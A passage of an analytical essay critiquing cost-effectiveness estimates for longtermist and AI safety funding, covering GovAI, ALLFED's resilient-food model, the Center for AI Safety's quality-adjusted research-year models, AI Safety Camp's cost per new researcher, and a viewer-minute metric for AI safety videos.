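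One of them, the price, comes from Linch Zhang of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off...* (2021) asks what effective altruists should pay to lower existential risk by one basis point. Zhang was comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point for projects with "resilient" estimates, and a string of quick guesses is not resilient. At $1 billion he leaned weakly against funding a project, though he would have supported research and seed money. So Zhang would probably not have paid the top of Sempere's price range.

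Zhang had arrived at $100 million by working backwards from one unnamed project that people had recently come to consider worth funding. He reached the higher prices by allowing for possibly being too optimistic about that project, and for how much money the movement might have later. In September 2022, the month of Sempere's post, he added a warning that the figures were "very not robust" and that he worried about people basing large decisions on them. He thought there were more reasons to raise the price than to lower it.

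According to *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism*, other people's answers clustered around $1 billion, but they don't settle the matter because the respondents were answering different questions. One respondent multiplied seven billion people by the $5,000 it costs to save a life through global health charities, which comes to $3.5 billion per basis point of extinction risk. Above that price, lowering extinction risk saves fewer lives per dollar than those charities do. But a funder choosing among longtermist projects needs to know how cheaply it can buy a basis point elsewhere.

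Sempere made this distinction himself in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), which he had written some years earlier for SoGive, a charity evaluator. He explained that good headphones might be worth $6,000 to him, but he wouldn't pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500. He calculated a demanding threshold of about $5.4 million per basis point by supposing that the people trying to reduce existential risk spent all their money, $3 billion to $15 billion, and thereby removed all the risk, which he put at 7% to 30%. He also set a ceiling of about $3 billion, based on the cost of mobilising tens of millions of workers, and thought funders should reject anything that costs more.

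At a price of $5.4 million, the mean of the GovAI ranges is worth $28 million and the median about $6 million. A research centre could spend that much within several years, so the funding decision is no longer obvious at this price.

### One guessed factor

The other guess is the effect itself. Sempere based the 5 points mostly on Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, becoming DeepMind's head of long-term strategy and governance. He called this method very crude and could imagine a better estimate anywhere from less than 0.5 points to more than 5. The table changes only the effect and keeps his other single guesses.

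| GovAI's effect | Reduction in risk | Worth at $5.4 million per basis point | Worth at $100 million | Worth at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16.2 basis points | $87 million | $1.6 billion | $16 billion |
| 0.5 points | 1.62 | $8.7 million | $162 million | $1.6 billion |
| 0.05 points | 0.162 | $870,000 | $16 million | $162 million |
| 0.005 points | 0.0162 | $87,000 | $1.6 million | $16 million |

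No evidence about GovAI could distinguish the second row from the third. Yet at $100 million per basis point, a grant of $429,770, the size of the 2018 one, would be worth making if it raised the chance of a good outcome by 0.0013 percentage points, or about one chance in 75,000. Almost any competent group with contacts at a leading AI company would meet that threshold. The chain can help a funder decide whether to support such groups at all, but it can't help choose between them, because they would differ mainly in a factor the evaluator made up.

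Sempere's later piece for SoGive offers a check on the 5 points. In it, he estimated that the whole AI safety community had lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2%, or 1 to 200 basis points. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 14 basis points. That is slightly less than the reduction he attributed to GovAI alone in his single guesses, and about a fifth of the 72 basis points he priced. SoGive's editors suspected that the community's effect could be higher than his range. Even so, both sets of numbers can hardly be right unless GovAI accounts for a very large part of everything the field has achieved. If GovAI's share were 2% of the middle figure, it would have reduced the risk by about 0.3 basis points.

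He preferred to start from the whole community because its total effect is large enough to have intuitions about, while one researcher's effect is too small to picture. An organisation like GovAI is in between.

The code also rules out harm, because no range goes below zero. Sempere wasn't sure that the AI safety community had done more good than harm, since it may have alerted less scrupulous people to how powerful AI could become. If there were a 30% chance that GovAI did as much harm as it otherwise does good, its expected effect would fall by 60%. That is a smaller difference than the one between using 5 points and 0.5, but if the chance were above 50%, the expected effect would be negative and funding GovAI wouldn't be justified at any price per basis point.

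### From the organisation to the grant

The chain covers everything GovAI does, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of any one grant. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant went to Dafoe's group before he joined DeepMind. To value that grant, an evaluator would need at least two more factors: the share of GovAI's eventual effect that depended on the money, and the chance that nobody else would have provided it. With invented values of a tenth for the share and a fifth for the chance, the grant reduced risk by 16.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.32 basis points. At $100 million per basis point, that is still worth about 75 times what Open Philanthropy paid.

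Sempere noted that the two methods in his post agreed, since the panel that compared the grants in pairs also rated this grant very highly. But he wrote both the chain and the panel's briefing, so the methods' agreement is weak evidence that either is correct.

### Field-building

Lifland trusted the GovAI estimate even less than he trusted most quick calculations, mainly because it doesn't model field-building, the work of drawing capable people into AI governance and training them. He thought most of GovAI's impact would come from field-building, and he believed GovAI thought so too. Sempere replied that his chain did represent a real part of GovAI's plan, which was to have people in positions to put safety strategies into practice. He saw Dafoe's job as evidence that this was happening, so he still considered the rough estimate meaningful.

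The reply defends the path included in the estimate but doesn't address the criticism that another path is missing. Leaving out a path would, on its own, make the estimate too low, yet Lifland found it too optimistic. His two criticisms could both be right if GovAI has little influence on DeepMind's decisions but a good deal on who enters the field. In that case, Sempere attributed most of the impact to the wrong path, and his total would be right only by luck.

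Open Philanthropy, the funder, seems to have had a third path in mind, through research. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists the GovAI grants as an example of research on how AI may develop and which intermediate goals are worth pursuing, and lists field-building separately. Placing people at DeepMind, training newcomers and doing useful research would each need its own chain. For field-building, the chain might be the number of people who enter the field because of GovAI, the share who reach influential positions, and the difference each makes there, which is as hard to guess as the 5 points.

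### ALLFED's model of food after a catastrophe

ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, had multiplied along a path to impact years earlier and in far more detail, using a model published in Denkenberger (2018), *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*. David Denkenberger's main scenario is a nuclear war in which smoke from many burning cities blocks sunlight for five years or more. Stored food would last about half a year, and he expected about six billion people to starve. ALLFED studies foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, bacteria that feed on natural gas, and nutrients extracted from leaves.

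The chain has three main factors: the probability of the catastrophe, the share of humanity's long-term potential it would destroy, and the share of that loss that preparation would prevent. In a simple example Denkenberger gave later, a full-scale nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening over 30 years and would destroy 10% of the long-term potential, and preparation would prevent half of that loss. Preparation is then worth 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.5%, or 50 basis points, of that potential.

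The actual model used distributions and included a second kind of catastrophe, a shortfall of about 10% in the world's food production. A large volcanic eruption, a regional nuclear war or several bad harvests at once could cause such a shortfall, and Denkenberger put the chance of one at 3% a year. The table gives the means of the other inputs.

| Input | Full-scale nuclear war | 10% food shortfall |
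|---|---|---|
| Loss of long-term potential without ALLFED | 17% | 5% |
| Share of the loss that ALLFED's work so far prevents | 4% | 5% |
| Further share that $100 million would prevent | 17% | 25% |
| Deduction for moral hazard | 4% | 2% |

Moral hazard here means that governments with a plan for feeding people might become less afraid of war. The first three rows come from a survey that Denkenberger sent to 31 global catastrophe researchers. Seven people replied, including Denkenberger himself. Multiplying the means for food shortfalls, 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.98, gives about 3.7 basis points for each year that the world is prepared. This result depends on the seven respondents' opinions of what $100 million could do.

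### Confidence of beating AI safety

Denkenberger judged ALLFED by comparing it with AI safety work rather than by its cost per basis point. He modified a model of AI safety's cost-effectiveness from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a student-run charity research effort. Replacing some distributions that had allowed negative probabilities was enough on its own to double the estimated cost-effectiveness of AI safety. He also assumed logarithmic returns, so that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent.

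With these assumptions, the next dollar for ALLFED's cause was 300 times as cost-effective as a dollar for AI safety, and the hundred-millionth dollar was three times as cost-effective. In his summary, he was about 95% confident that the next dollar would be more cost-effective than a dollar for AI safety (about 90% in the body of the same post) and about 60% confident that the hundred-millionth would be. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global catastrophes, entered his own estimates and got about 100% and 80%.

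If ALLFED's advantage over AI safety follows a lognormal distribution, and the next dollar is 100 times as good as the hundred-millionth, then the 95% and 60% confidence figures imply that the next dollar's median advantage is a factor of about 230. The 90% interval runs from about 1 to more than 50,000. The 95% confidence therefore reflects an enormous estimated advantage with almost as much uncertainty, rather than a precise measurement.

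A commenter objected early on to the probability of war, which Denkenberger had taken from a study of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. Its upper bound was 7% a year, which implies a war about every 14 years and a 0.4% chance of getting through 75 years without one. Denkenberger had argued that the study left out deliberate attacks and wars involving China, so the true risk might be higher than its estimate. That supports a higher central estimate, but the decades without a nuclear exchange are still strong evidence against the top of the range.

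### Sempere's inputs

Sempere reran the model in 2021 for his *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*. He appreciated having a quantified model to respond to, but disagreed heavily with some of it. With his own inputs, the probability that the next dollar was better spent on ALLFED's cause than on AI safety fell from 95% to about 50%. For a $100 million programme, he got 15%. He endorsed the 50% figure, but said his actual probability for the larger programme would be higher than 15%.

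Under the lognormal shape above, a fall from 95% to 50% eliminates a median advantage of about 230-fold, and changing a few inputs was enough to cause it. In the discussion, Sempere said he read ALLFED's model as assuming that $30 million to $200 million would prevent 3% to 50% of the damage from a nuclear war. He had assumed that $50 million to $50 billion would prevent 0% to 5%. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of his cost range is about $1.6 billion, roughly 20 times the midpoint of ALLFED's. His notes mention the F-35 fighter jet, a programme notorious for cost overruns.

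Part of the gap arose because Sempere thought ALLFED was claiming to save a share of humanity's entire future, when it meant a share of what the catastrophe would destroy. In Denkenberger's example, that misreading makes ALLFED's claim look ten times as large as it is. After Denkenberger explained this, Sempere tripled the top of his range from 5% to 15%. He updated the model but not the post, and said that this changed his estimates slightly. The published 50% and 15% both predate the correction, so he would presumably consider them too low.

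They had also estimated the costs of different plans. Sempere meant serious preparation, with some factories already running and supply chains in place. Denkenberger wanted to pay for research and planning, and countries would then convert paper mills and other plants after the catastrophe. He cited an estimate that without alternatives to stored food, governments and households would spend about $90 trillion on it and only about 10% of people would survive. With cheap alternatives, the same estimate put the cost at about $20 trillion and survival at 97%.

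Sempere answered that his estimate of the benefit might be 2 to 10 times lower for the cheaper plan. He expected governments to ignore parts of any plan, carry out others badly and forget the rest over the years. As a test of intuition, he asked what someone with $100 million in 1980 could have done about a future pandemic or financial crisis without knowing the details. He doubted that they could have reduced the harm from Covid or the 2008 crash by more than 10%. Denkenberger replied that governments had already spent billions preparing for pandemics, but he could find nobody preparing to feed whole populations for several years. He added that the first money spent on a problem usually does the most good.

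That is a fair reason to expect high returns on research, but it doesn't address the steps that worried Sempere. He later wrote that ALLFED is difficult to model because its impact in a crisis depends on somebody listening and then somebody else carrying out its ideas. If each has a one in three chance, the estimate falls by a factor of nine, which is within the range he gave.

Sempere's rerun with a sceptic's inputs still gave this work an even chance of beating AI safety. He did not trust the original 95%, but he found the case for somebody doing the work stronger than he had expected. He was less sure about ALLFED itself. Some of his colleagues doubted the quality of its work, and he wanted independent experts to assess it.

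### Reviews of the published model

ALLFED became more confident that funding resilient foods is more cost-effective than funding AI safety. *Long Term Cost-effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) reported 98% confidence for the next dollar and 84% for the hundred-millionth, up from 95% and 60% in the earlier post. Reversing the result required setting the three to five most important inputs to pessimistic values at the same time.

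The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, then had three people assess the paper, and they gave it overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The harshest reviewer thought it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent about 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war, because the figure left out the cost of spreading the knowledge and stocking raw materials, and depended on distribution networks surviving. The authors conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. Sempere had changed this input the most.

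The same reviewer objected to using AI safety as the benchmark, because a mediocre case for resilient foods would look excellent next to a poor case for AI safety. If both did harm, the model's results could even favor funding the less harmful one. The authors answered that they wanted to attract money to food research by comparing it with a cause that many people already considered a priority, and weren't trying to take money from AI safety. The problem remains, because a funder reading "84%" can't tell whether it reflects a strong case for resilient foods or a weak one for AI safety.

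In their reply they also gave an absolute figure, a median gain of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of humanity's long-term potential per dollar, which they equated with 500 basis points per billion dollars. The two figures are inconsistent, because multiplying the first by a billion gives 0.2, or 2,000 basis points. They imply prices of $500,000 and $2 million per basis point respectively, both below the $5.4 million that Sempere regarded as an ambitious threshold. Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities later made a very rough estimate for a pilot project to scale up food production quickly, and got about $260 million per basis point, with a 70% interval of "$2.2 million to $2.7 billion". Her central figure is at least 130 times either price implied by ALLFED's numbers, and the bottom of her interval is slightly above the higher one.

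The comparison's assumptions about AI are also out of date. In a 2026 discussion, Denkenberger recalled that the papers had assumed total AI safety spending of only $3 billion, and said that far more now seemed certain. With logarithmic returns, tripling that total would cut the value of the last dollar to a third. He thought that annual nuclear risk had risen too, and that the comparison had therefore not changed much overall.

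### Eleven organisations without a final number

ALLFED was one of 12 organisations in Sempere's 2021 review, and the only one with a complete model he could rerun. He had hoped to produce estimates like GiveWell's, but many orders of magnitude more uncertain. Wide ranges alone would not have prevented him from comparing organisations. If one produced "1 to 1,000,000" units of value from a given amount of money and another "0.01 to 1,000", he would choose the first, although the ranges overlap. If the ranges are treated as independent lognormal distributions, the first organisation has an 85% chance of being better.

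He stopped because he still had open questions about every organisation and had no common unit for their results. He considered counting research projects weighted by quality, but a good project in one field may matter far more than a good one in another. He also considered the "microtopia", a millionth of the value of an ideal long-term future, but it is hard to connect to anything an organisation does. A third option was to compare results with the last dollar that Open Philanthropy spends on longtermist work, but that requires someone to value that dollar.

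Sempere couldn't yet see the later steps of the path for some organisations. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which tries to make British policy more far-sighted, had spent about $40,000 on one full-time employee in 2020 and recruited 75 parliamentarians. It said it hadn't yet changed any government policy. Sempere thought it was building useful influence very cheaply, but longtermists hadn't agreed on an ambitious set of policies for it to promote, so an evaluator would have to guess the value of laws that nobody had drafted.

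To evaluate the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, he read testimony to Congress and found it thoughtful, but couldn't tell whether it had affected policy. In the end he relied on Open Philanthropy having given the centre $55 million in 2019 and another $8 million in 2021. That may be sensible for a reader with little time, but it would be circular as an outside evaluation of Open Philanthropy's grant.

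Sempere's one attempt to measure a whole organisation's output depended heavily on a single conversion rate. He guessed that 100 votes on LessWrong posts correspond to two weeks of a researcher's work, so the 40,000 votes of 2020 would equal about 17 years of research. The site had about six staff, and he concluded that it produced substantially more than a year of research per year of staff time. At one week per 100 votes, the total is about eight years and the conclusion barely holds. Even at two weeks, it fails if people would have published two-thirds of the work elsewhere, and Sempere called whether they would have done so a key question.

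80,000 Hours had better data than any of the others, because it tracked how many people changed their career plans after using its advice. But it believed those changes captured only a minority of its value, and much of the rest came from spreading ideas. Sempere could have estimated the value of the career changes, guessed what fraction of the total they made up, and divided. He wrote that in his experience this method leads to large errors. If the career changes are worth 100 units and make up 40% of the total, the organisation is worth 250 units, but if they make up 5%, it is worth 2,000.

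He spent between two weeks and a month, part-time, on all 12 and came away thinking some were probably much more valuable than others for the same money. He also thought more time wouldn't remove one obstacle, which is that longtermists deliberately look for good that is hard to measure because they expect others to have neglected it. Their best projects may therefore be the ones for which an evaluator has the fewest numbers to multiply.

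## Estimates in research years: Center for AI Safety programmes and AI Safety Camp

Sempere's 2021 review lacked a common unit for research in different fields. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published models it had commissioned, which give each research topic its own weight. They measure research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), an intermediate measure like the viewer-minutes that others later used for videos. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four student programmes, and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* covers three for people already working in machine learning (ML).

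The Center for AI Safety preferred research years to basis points of risk because it is easier to find out how many researchers a programme affects and what they work on. The drawback is that work other than research, such as that of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, has no value in these models. The influence on DeepMind that Sempere credited to GovAI would therefore score zero.

### What counts as one QARY

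One QARY is a year's work (2,000 hours) by a research scientist who has average ability for the ML field, is at peak productivity, and works today on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Research on adversarial robustness tries to keep deliberately misleading inputs from fooling AI systems. The Center for AI Safety weights other work against this baseline. It counts a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or a doctoral student as a tenth of one. It considers research on trojans, hidden behaviours planted in an AI system, ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It gives some topics a relevance of 100 and others zero.

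The formula for one participant runs over the 60 years after the programme starts:

QARYs = role × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

An evaluator calculates this with and without the programme, multiplies the difference by the number of participants, and divides by the cost. In CAIS's simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates who graduate in two years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist, and the programme moves their future research from an irrelevant topic to adversarial robustness for the remaining 58 years. With no discounting, each student yields 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The programme yields 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

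The real estimates are below, with two hypothetical grants to individual researchers as baselines.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days for high-school students, with scholarships) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML safety summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
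| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize contest) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large ML conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Baseline: a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Baseline: a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social is estimated to be about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas, at 29,000 QARYs per $1 million. Spending $1 million at that rate is impossible, because it would pay for 192 socials and NeurIPS takes place once a year. The Center for AI Safety expected socials to scale much less well than workshops or prizes. It also estimated that the workshop would still produce 250 of its 360 QARYs with $75,000 less in prize money. On that estimate, the first $35,000 produces about 7,000 QARYs per $1 million, and the other $75,000 about 1,500.

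### One social, from inputs to result

CAIS published its results for each stage of the formula. For the social, the first stage implies about 300 attendees. CAIS very roughly counted everyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The second stage implies that the average attendee counted as 2.2 scientists, because some were professors, who each count as ten.

A reader who went through the code found the next input. The social raises the average relevance of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.2574, a gain of about 0.051, and most of the rest is multiplication:

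300 × 2.2 × 60 years × 0.051 ≈ 2,000 QARYs

CAIS's figure at this stage is 2,100, and the difference is due to rounding. Lower productivity, departures from AI and the time discount then reduce the total by a factor of about 14, to 150.

The reader was surprised that a social event could make people's research 25% more relevant. The gain seemed to come from assuming that 103 attendees each improved by 0.2 and spreading that over 400 people, although the code's attendance distribution averaged about 312. The reader thought one of those numbers was probably wrong, and still found half a QARY per attendee hard to believe.

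A gain of 0.051 across 300 attendees is equivalent to 15 average attendees switching from irrelevant topics to adversarial robustness for the rest of their careers, or one or two switching to trojans. One or two such switches from a party of 300 are possible and would be good value at $5,200, but CAIS didn't identify any. It asked people involved in the programmes what they believed participants worked on before and after, and wrote that this "is not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter".

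### Which inputs decide the results

The next table gives the QARYs after each stage, so the last column matches the published results. The first column uses 1.16 QARYs per person from the simple student example, or 0.6 from a similar example for professionals.

| Programme | Number of participants | Careers and roles | Ability and relevance | Productivity, departures and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
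| Atlas | 130 | 350 | 3,100 | 43 |
| ML safety course | 64 | 90 | 340 | 6.4 |
| Student group | 180 | 170 | 980 | 50 |
| Stipends | 28 | 130 | 900 | 17 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 120 | 45 | 360 | 26 |
| NeurIPS workshop | 340 | 710 | 5,200 | 360 |
| NeurIPS social | 180 | 400 | 2,100 | 150 |

Atlas does well until the last stage, but it needs a budget of $9 million. The first column implies about 110 students at roughly $80,000 each, while the stipends went to about 24 students at $2,000 each. Atlas's organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs, so the Center for AI Safety leaned towards optimistic values where it was deeply unsure. It also left out everything Atlas did apart from producing safety researchers, a serious omission because the programme was mainly about rationality. Still, Atlas would have to be worth 30 times the estimate to match the student group.

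Relevance matters more than any other contested input, and CAIS sets it by judgement. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, CAIS assumed that contestants other than engineers already spent half their research on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. It then assumed that 2% of their research would shift to trojans after the contest, raising the average to 5.15. This figure is correct if the 2% refers only to the half that wasn't on trojans. If it refers to all their research, which seems to be the meaning of the text, the average should be 5.25 and the lasting effect is twice as large.

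Changing the topic affects the result far more. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) estimates that a contest on making AI systems averse to seeking power, a topic it rates at 100, would yield 490 QARYs with $15,000 less in prizes, 19 times the yield of the real contest. CAIS acknowledges that two plausible views of relevance could give results three orders of magnitude apart, so its ranking of the contest (390) just above the stipends (340) is not meaningful.

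### The value of a later research year

CAIS treats research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today. After eight years, about the time a third-year undergraduate needs to finish a doctorate, a year of research is worth 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17 of a year today. Even an endless career starting today is worth less than five years of research done today. On its own, the discount would divide the value of a career from year 2 to year 60 by 20, and the value of one that starts in year 8 by almost 70. This is why the last stage lowers the estimates for the student programmes by much more than the 14-fold drop for professionals.

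The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) defends its 20% annual discount on later research on the grounds that new research fields often grow exponentially. It argues that if work on understanding the internals of AI models had started a year earlier, that field might have 20% more researchers. CAIS finds even a 30% discount plausible, but acknowledges that others think the best safety research has to wait for more advanced models. At CAIS's 20% discount, a year of research today is worth about six years of research eight years from now, but it would be worth only 0.23 of a year to someone who values research 20% more for each year it is delayed.

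This disagreement can reverse the ranking. At very low or negative discount rates, the stipends rank above every other programme, including the social. The student group, which includes doctoral students who will produce research soon, is the best student programme at very high discount rates but ties for last at very low ones. A donor who disagrees with CAIS about timing therefore can't simply rescale its table.

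### The baselines that puzzled readers

In both baselines, a grant moves a researcher from an irrelevant topic to research on trojans, and the benefit ends when the funding ends. CAIS valued one year of a scientist's work at 84 QARYs and five years of a doctoral student's work at 8.7. In the discussion of the student programmes, a reader who remembered the figures as 87 and 8 asked how funding one person could produce so many research years.

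One of the modellers replied that the Center for AI Safety assumes a scientist with ten times the average ability, working on a topic with ten times the standard relevance. Multiplying these gives 100 QARYs. A discount factor averaging just under 0.9 over the year and productivity slightly below its peak reduce the total to 84.

For the doctoral student, the modeller multiplied the same 100 by 0.5 for productivity, 0.1 for a student's role, 5 years and 0.5 for the discount, which gives 12.5. The modeller wrote that correcting the rough inputs would bring this to 8.4, slightly below the published 8.7. But a 20% discount averages about 0.6 over five years, which raises the product to 15, so some other factor in the model must be well below the value in the reply.

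Another reader couldn't find the tenfold ability multiplier in the code. Every ability setting in the parameter files was 1, and so was the average ability that the program printed for each model. Nobody in the thread answered the reader's question. The published 84 requires a factor of about 100, so the multiplier may enter the calculation elsewhere.

How good the programmes look depends on the multiplier. Without it, the scientist would yield 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million. The ML safety course, which CAIS described as lagging behind the baselines, would be slightly better than paying a scientist. The student group would go from a little worse than that baseline to eight times better. CAIS's baseline is appropriate for a funder who can reliably pick researchers with ten times the average ability, but most funders probably can't.

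### AI Safety Camp: counting new researchers

Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin asked a simpler question about AI Safety Camp, namely how much it spends for each person who becomes a safety researcher because of it. Holton carried out the investigation, and the two wrote the assessment for Arb Research, whose directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both taken part in QURI's pairwise experiment.

He surveyed participants from every camp and received 24 replies, from about 10% of them. Since people with strong opinions are more likely to answer surveys, he also had the careers of 101 participants in the fourth to sixth camps looked up, whether or not they had replied. The two sources support four different rates.

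| Who counts as a new researcher | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First AI or AI safety publication came after the camp (camp project excluded) | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, but only people who plausibly changed course and had no earlier experience in related research | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, assuming the camp converted none of the people who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

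Holton trusted the 7.9% most and thought there was a 70% chance that the true rate was between 5% and 10%. With only eight cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 4% to 15%. The larger uncertainty is whether those eight would have entered the field anyway. They had no research background, but they were interested enough in AI safety to apply, and Holton had no comparison group. If half of them would have entered anyway, the cost per additional researcher doubles.

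The organisers had proposed annual budgets of $60,000 to $300,000, and Holton assumed 100 participants a year. Each new researcher costs $6,000 to $12,000 at the lower budget and $30,000 to $60,000 at the higher one. The summary gives a range of $12,000 to $30,000, which is exactly the gap between those two ranges. That makes it the wrong range for a donor who knows, as donors normally would, which of the two budgets they are being asked to fund.

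The rates may not apply to newer camps either. The organisers ran all three tracked camps online, and attendance grew from 32 in the fourth camp to 130 in the ninth. One former participant said in the discussion that the camp had mainly given them the confidence to try research, and imagined that this effect was 20 times stronger in person.

Holton had expected to find virtually nobody whose career had changed because of the camp, so the clear examples surprised him. He named Fabien Roger, then at the research group Redwood Research, as representative of the eight. He could not assess the quality of anyone's research, and assumed that more safety research is good. He tentatively concluded that creating a researcher was slightly more valuable than funding a typical project. This conclusion holds only if the field needs people more than money, and he wasn't sure it did.

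### Several programmes, one researcher

For comparison, Holton used the LTFF's grants to people learning to do safety research, which averaged $53,000 for a year. He also estimated that the fund paid about $80,000 a year to support a researcher. A representative of MATS, which pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, objected to comparing a year of research with the cost of a new researcher. They thought the field needed both, and that training and mentorship were scarcer than money.

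MATS also thinks much of its value comes from helping people become researchers sooner, because many of its participants would have become researchers eventually. Holton's method doesn't count this benefit, but a QARY model does. With a 20% annual discount, starting a long career two years early adds 36% of what the career would be worth if it started now. Speeding up three such people therefore does slightly more good than bringing in one person who would otherwise never have entered the field.

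Some people attended both programmes. One commenter left a job, spent four months on an AI Safety Camp project while taking an introductory safety course, and then joined MATS. Suppose each of the three programmes spent $30,000 on this person and was essential to their becoming a researcher. Each could truthfully report one new researcher for $30,000, although the three together spent $90,000. This is the same problem as with Miles's two funders. A Shapley value would give each programme a third of the credit.

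### From $30,000 per researcher to QARYs

A commenter pointed Holton and Yagudin to the CAIS models, and Holton tried a conversion. He assumed that a new researcher does ten quality-adjusted, time-discounted years of research:

10 QARYs ÷ $30,000 = 333 QARYs per $1 million

He mistakenly thought this was similar to CAIS's estimate for the ML safety course, and concluded that the two approaches had comparable results. CAIS's final figure for the course is 19, less than a seventeenth of his. His result was close to CAIS's figure for the stipends, 340, and not far from an intermediate figure for the course, 270, which CAIS calculated before adjusting for relevance or applying a discount.

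Someone familiar with the CAIS framework replied that 333 was much too optimistic, because with a 20% discount no career can be worth ten years, and an engineer counts for only a tenth of a scientist. Holton then reduced the ten years to 4.5 and assumed that half the new researchers become scientists and the rest contribute nothing, which gave about 75 QARYs per $1 million. He added that a three-year delay before people start research would halve this again, to about 38.

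That is twice the figure for the course. At $60,000 per researcher it would be 19, the same as for the course, but this would prove very little because Holton had already taken the discount rate and role weights from CAIS. He was also still assuming average ability and a relevance of 1. If the new researchers worked on trojans, CAIS would multiply the result by ten.

The two studies are more independent when compared before adjusting for relevance and discounting. At that stage, CAIS credits the stipends with 130 years of research for $50,000. This is a little over two 58-year careers, at about $22,000 each. It credits the course with 90 years for $330,000, or about $210,000 per career. If half of AI Safety Camp's new researchers become scientists, Holton's range is $24,000 to $60,000 per scientist. The camp's cost therefore looks much closer to that of the stipends than to that of the course.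 This agreement is rough, since CAIS guessed its participants' career prospects and counts one future professor as ten careers.

### Evaluations paid for by the organisation being evaluated

An organisation with an interest in the results commissioned each study. The Center for AI Safety paid for models of its own programmes among others, though it said it did not necessarily endorse the numbers fully. The three programmes that scored best, the social, the workshop and the contest, were all its own. Its ML safety course scored badly, but the Center had already discontinued it.

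A deeper problem is that CAIS chose the relevance weights itself. An organisation that thinks trojans are important will run a contest about them and score it highly, even when acting in good faith, so the score can't be used to test whether the topic was the right choice. CAIS did make its estimates easier to dispute by publishing the code and admitting that most inputs came from "a short moment of thought".

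For the other study, the organisers of AI Safety Camp paid Arb $10,000 from separate funding, equal to between 3% and 17% of the annual budgets they had proposed. The organisers could comment on a draft before publication. Holton and Yagudin disclosed that both of Arb's directors had attended the camp and had friends among the people involved. The report describes Leech, one of those directors, as a typical researcher produced by the camp.

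AI Safety Camp's organisers needed the result for fundraising. Their appeal cited Arb's preliminary estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher and warned that the programme would probably end if it didn't raise enough money. Holton nevertheless published the 1.6% rate and the $60,000 estimate, which a purely promotional report would have left out. Bias is more likely to come from which evaluations get done, because organisers who expect a bad result have little reason to pay for an evaluation. Funders could reduce this bias by choosing the evaluator themselves and requiring in advance that the results be published.

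### Testing the predicted careers

These estimates include predictions about careers that can be checked. The Center for AI Safety recommended comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. Undergraduates from 2022 and 2023 have had time to start doctorates or take research jobs, so an evaluator could already compare their careers with the early steps of the model.

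Outcomes from a small programme would be weak evidence about whether its estimates were accurate. If each of the roughly 24 stipend recipients has a 9% chance of becoming a scientist, the expected number is about two, but there is a one in ten chance that none will. An evaluator would need to pool several years of recipients before a disappointing result was informative.

The best control group would be applicants who only just missed a place. AI Safety Camp is badly suited to this because it accepted about 80% of applicants in 2018, as one former participant recalled. The MATS representative said that MATS accepted about 15% of applicants and that many of those it rejected were very proficient. MATS could therefore follow up its participants and the applicants it narrowly rejected, and measure how much difference a place made.

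## Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar for AI safety videos

Most viewers of a YouTube video are anonymous, so an evaluator can't look up what became of them, as one could for a training camp's participants. But YouTube does record how long they watch. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), Marcus Abramovitch, one of Manifund's regrantors, and Austin Chen used minutes watched to compare ten AI safety channels and podcasts. They called this early work on a "GiveWell for AI Safety" and began with videos because the data were the easiest to get.

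### The formula and its inputs

The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM):

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

Multiplying the first three factors gives the total minutes people watched. For example, if a 12-minute video has 100,000 views and the average viewer watches a third of it, the total is 400,000 viewer-minutes. The other three factors are weights that the evaluator chooses.

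The audience weight is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence or at a turning point in their careers. Abramovitch expected most values to fall between 1 and 10, but suggested that an audience of only the US president might deserve a billion. Fidelity covers how well a video conveys its point and how important the point is, relative to an average minute of Robert Miles's videos. A video has a fidelity of 0.5 if the evaluator would give up two minutes of it for one minute of Miles's videos. The message weight runs from 1, for the message the evaluator most wants to spread, to −1, for its opposite.

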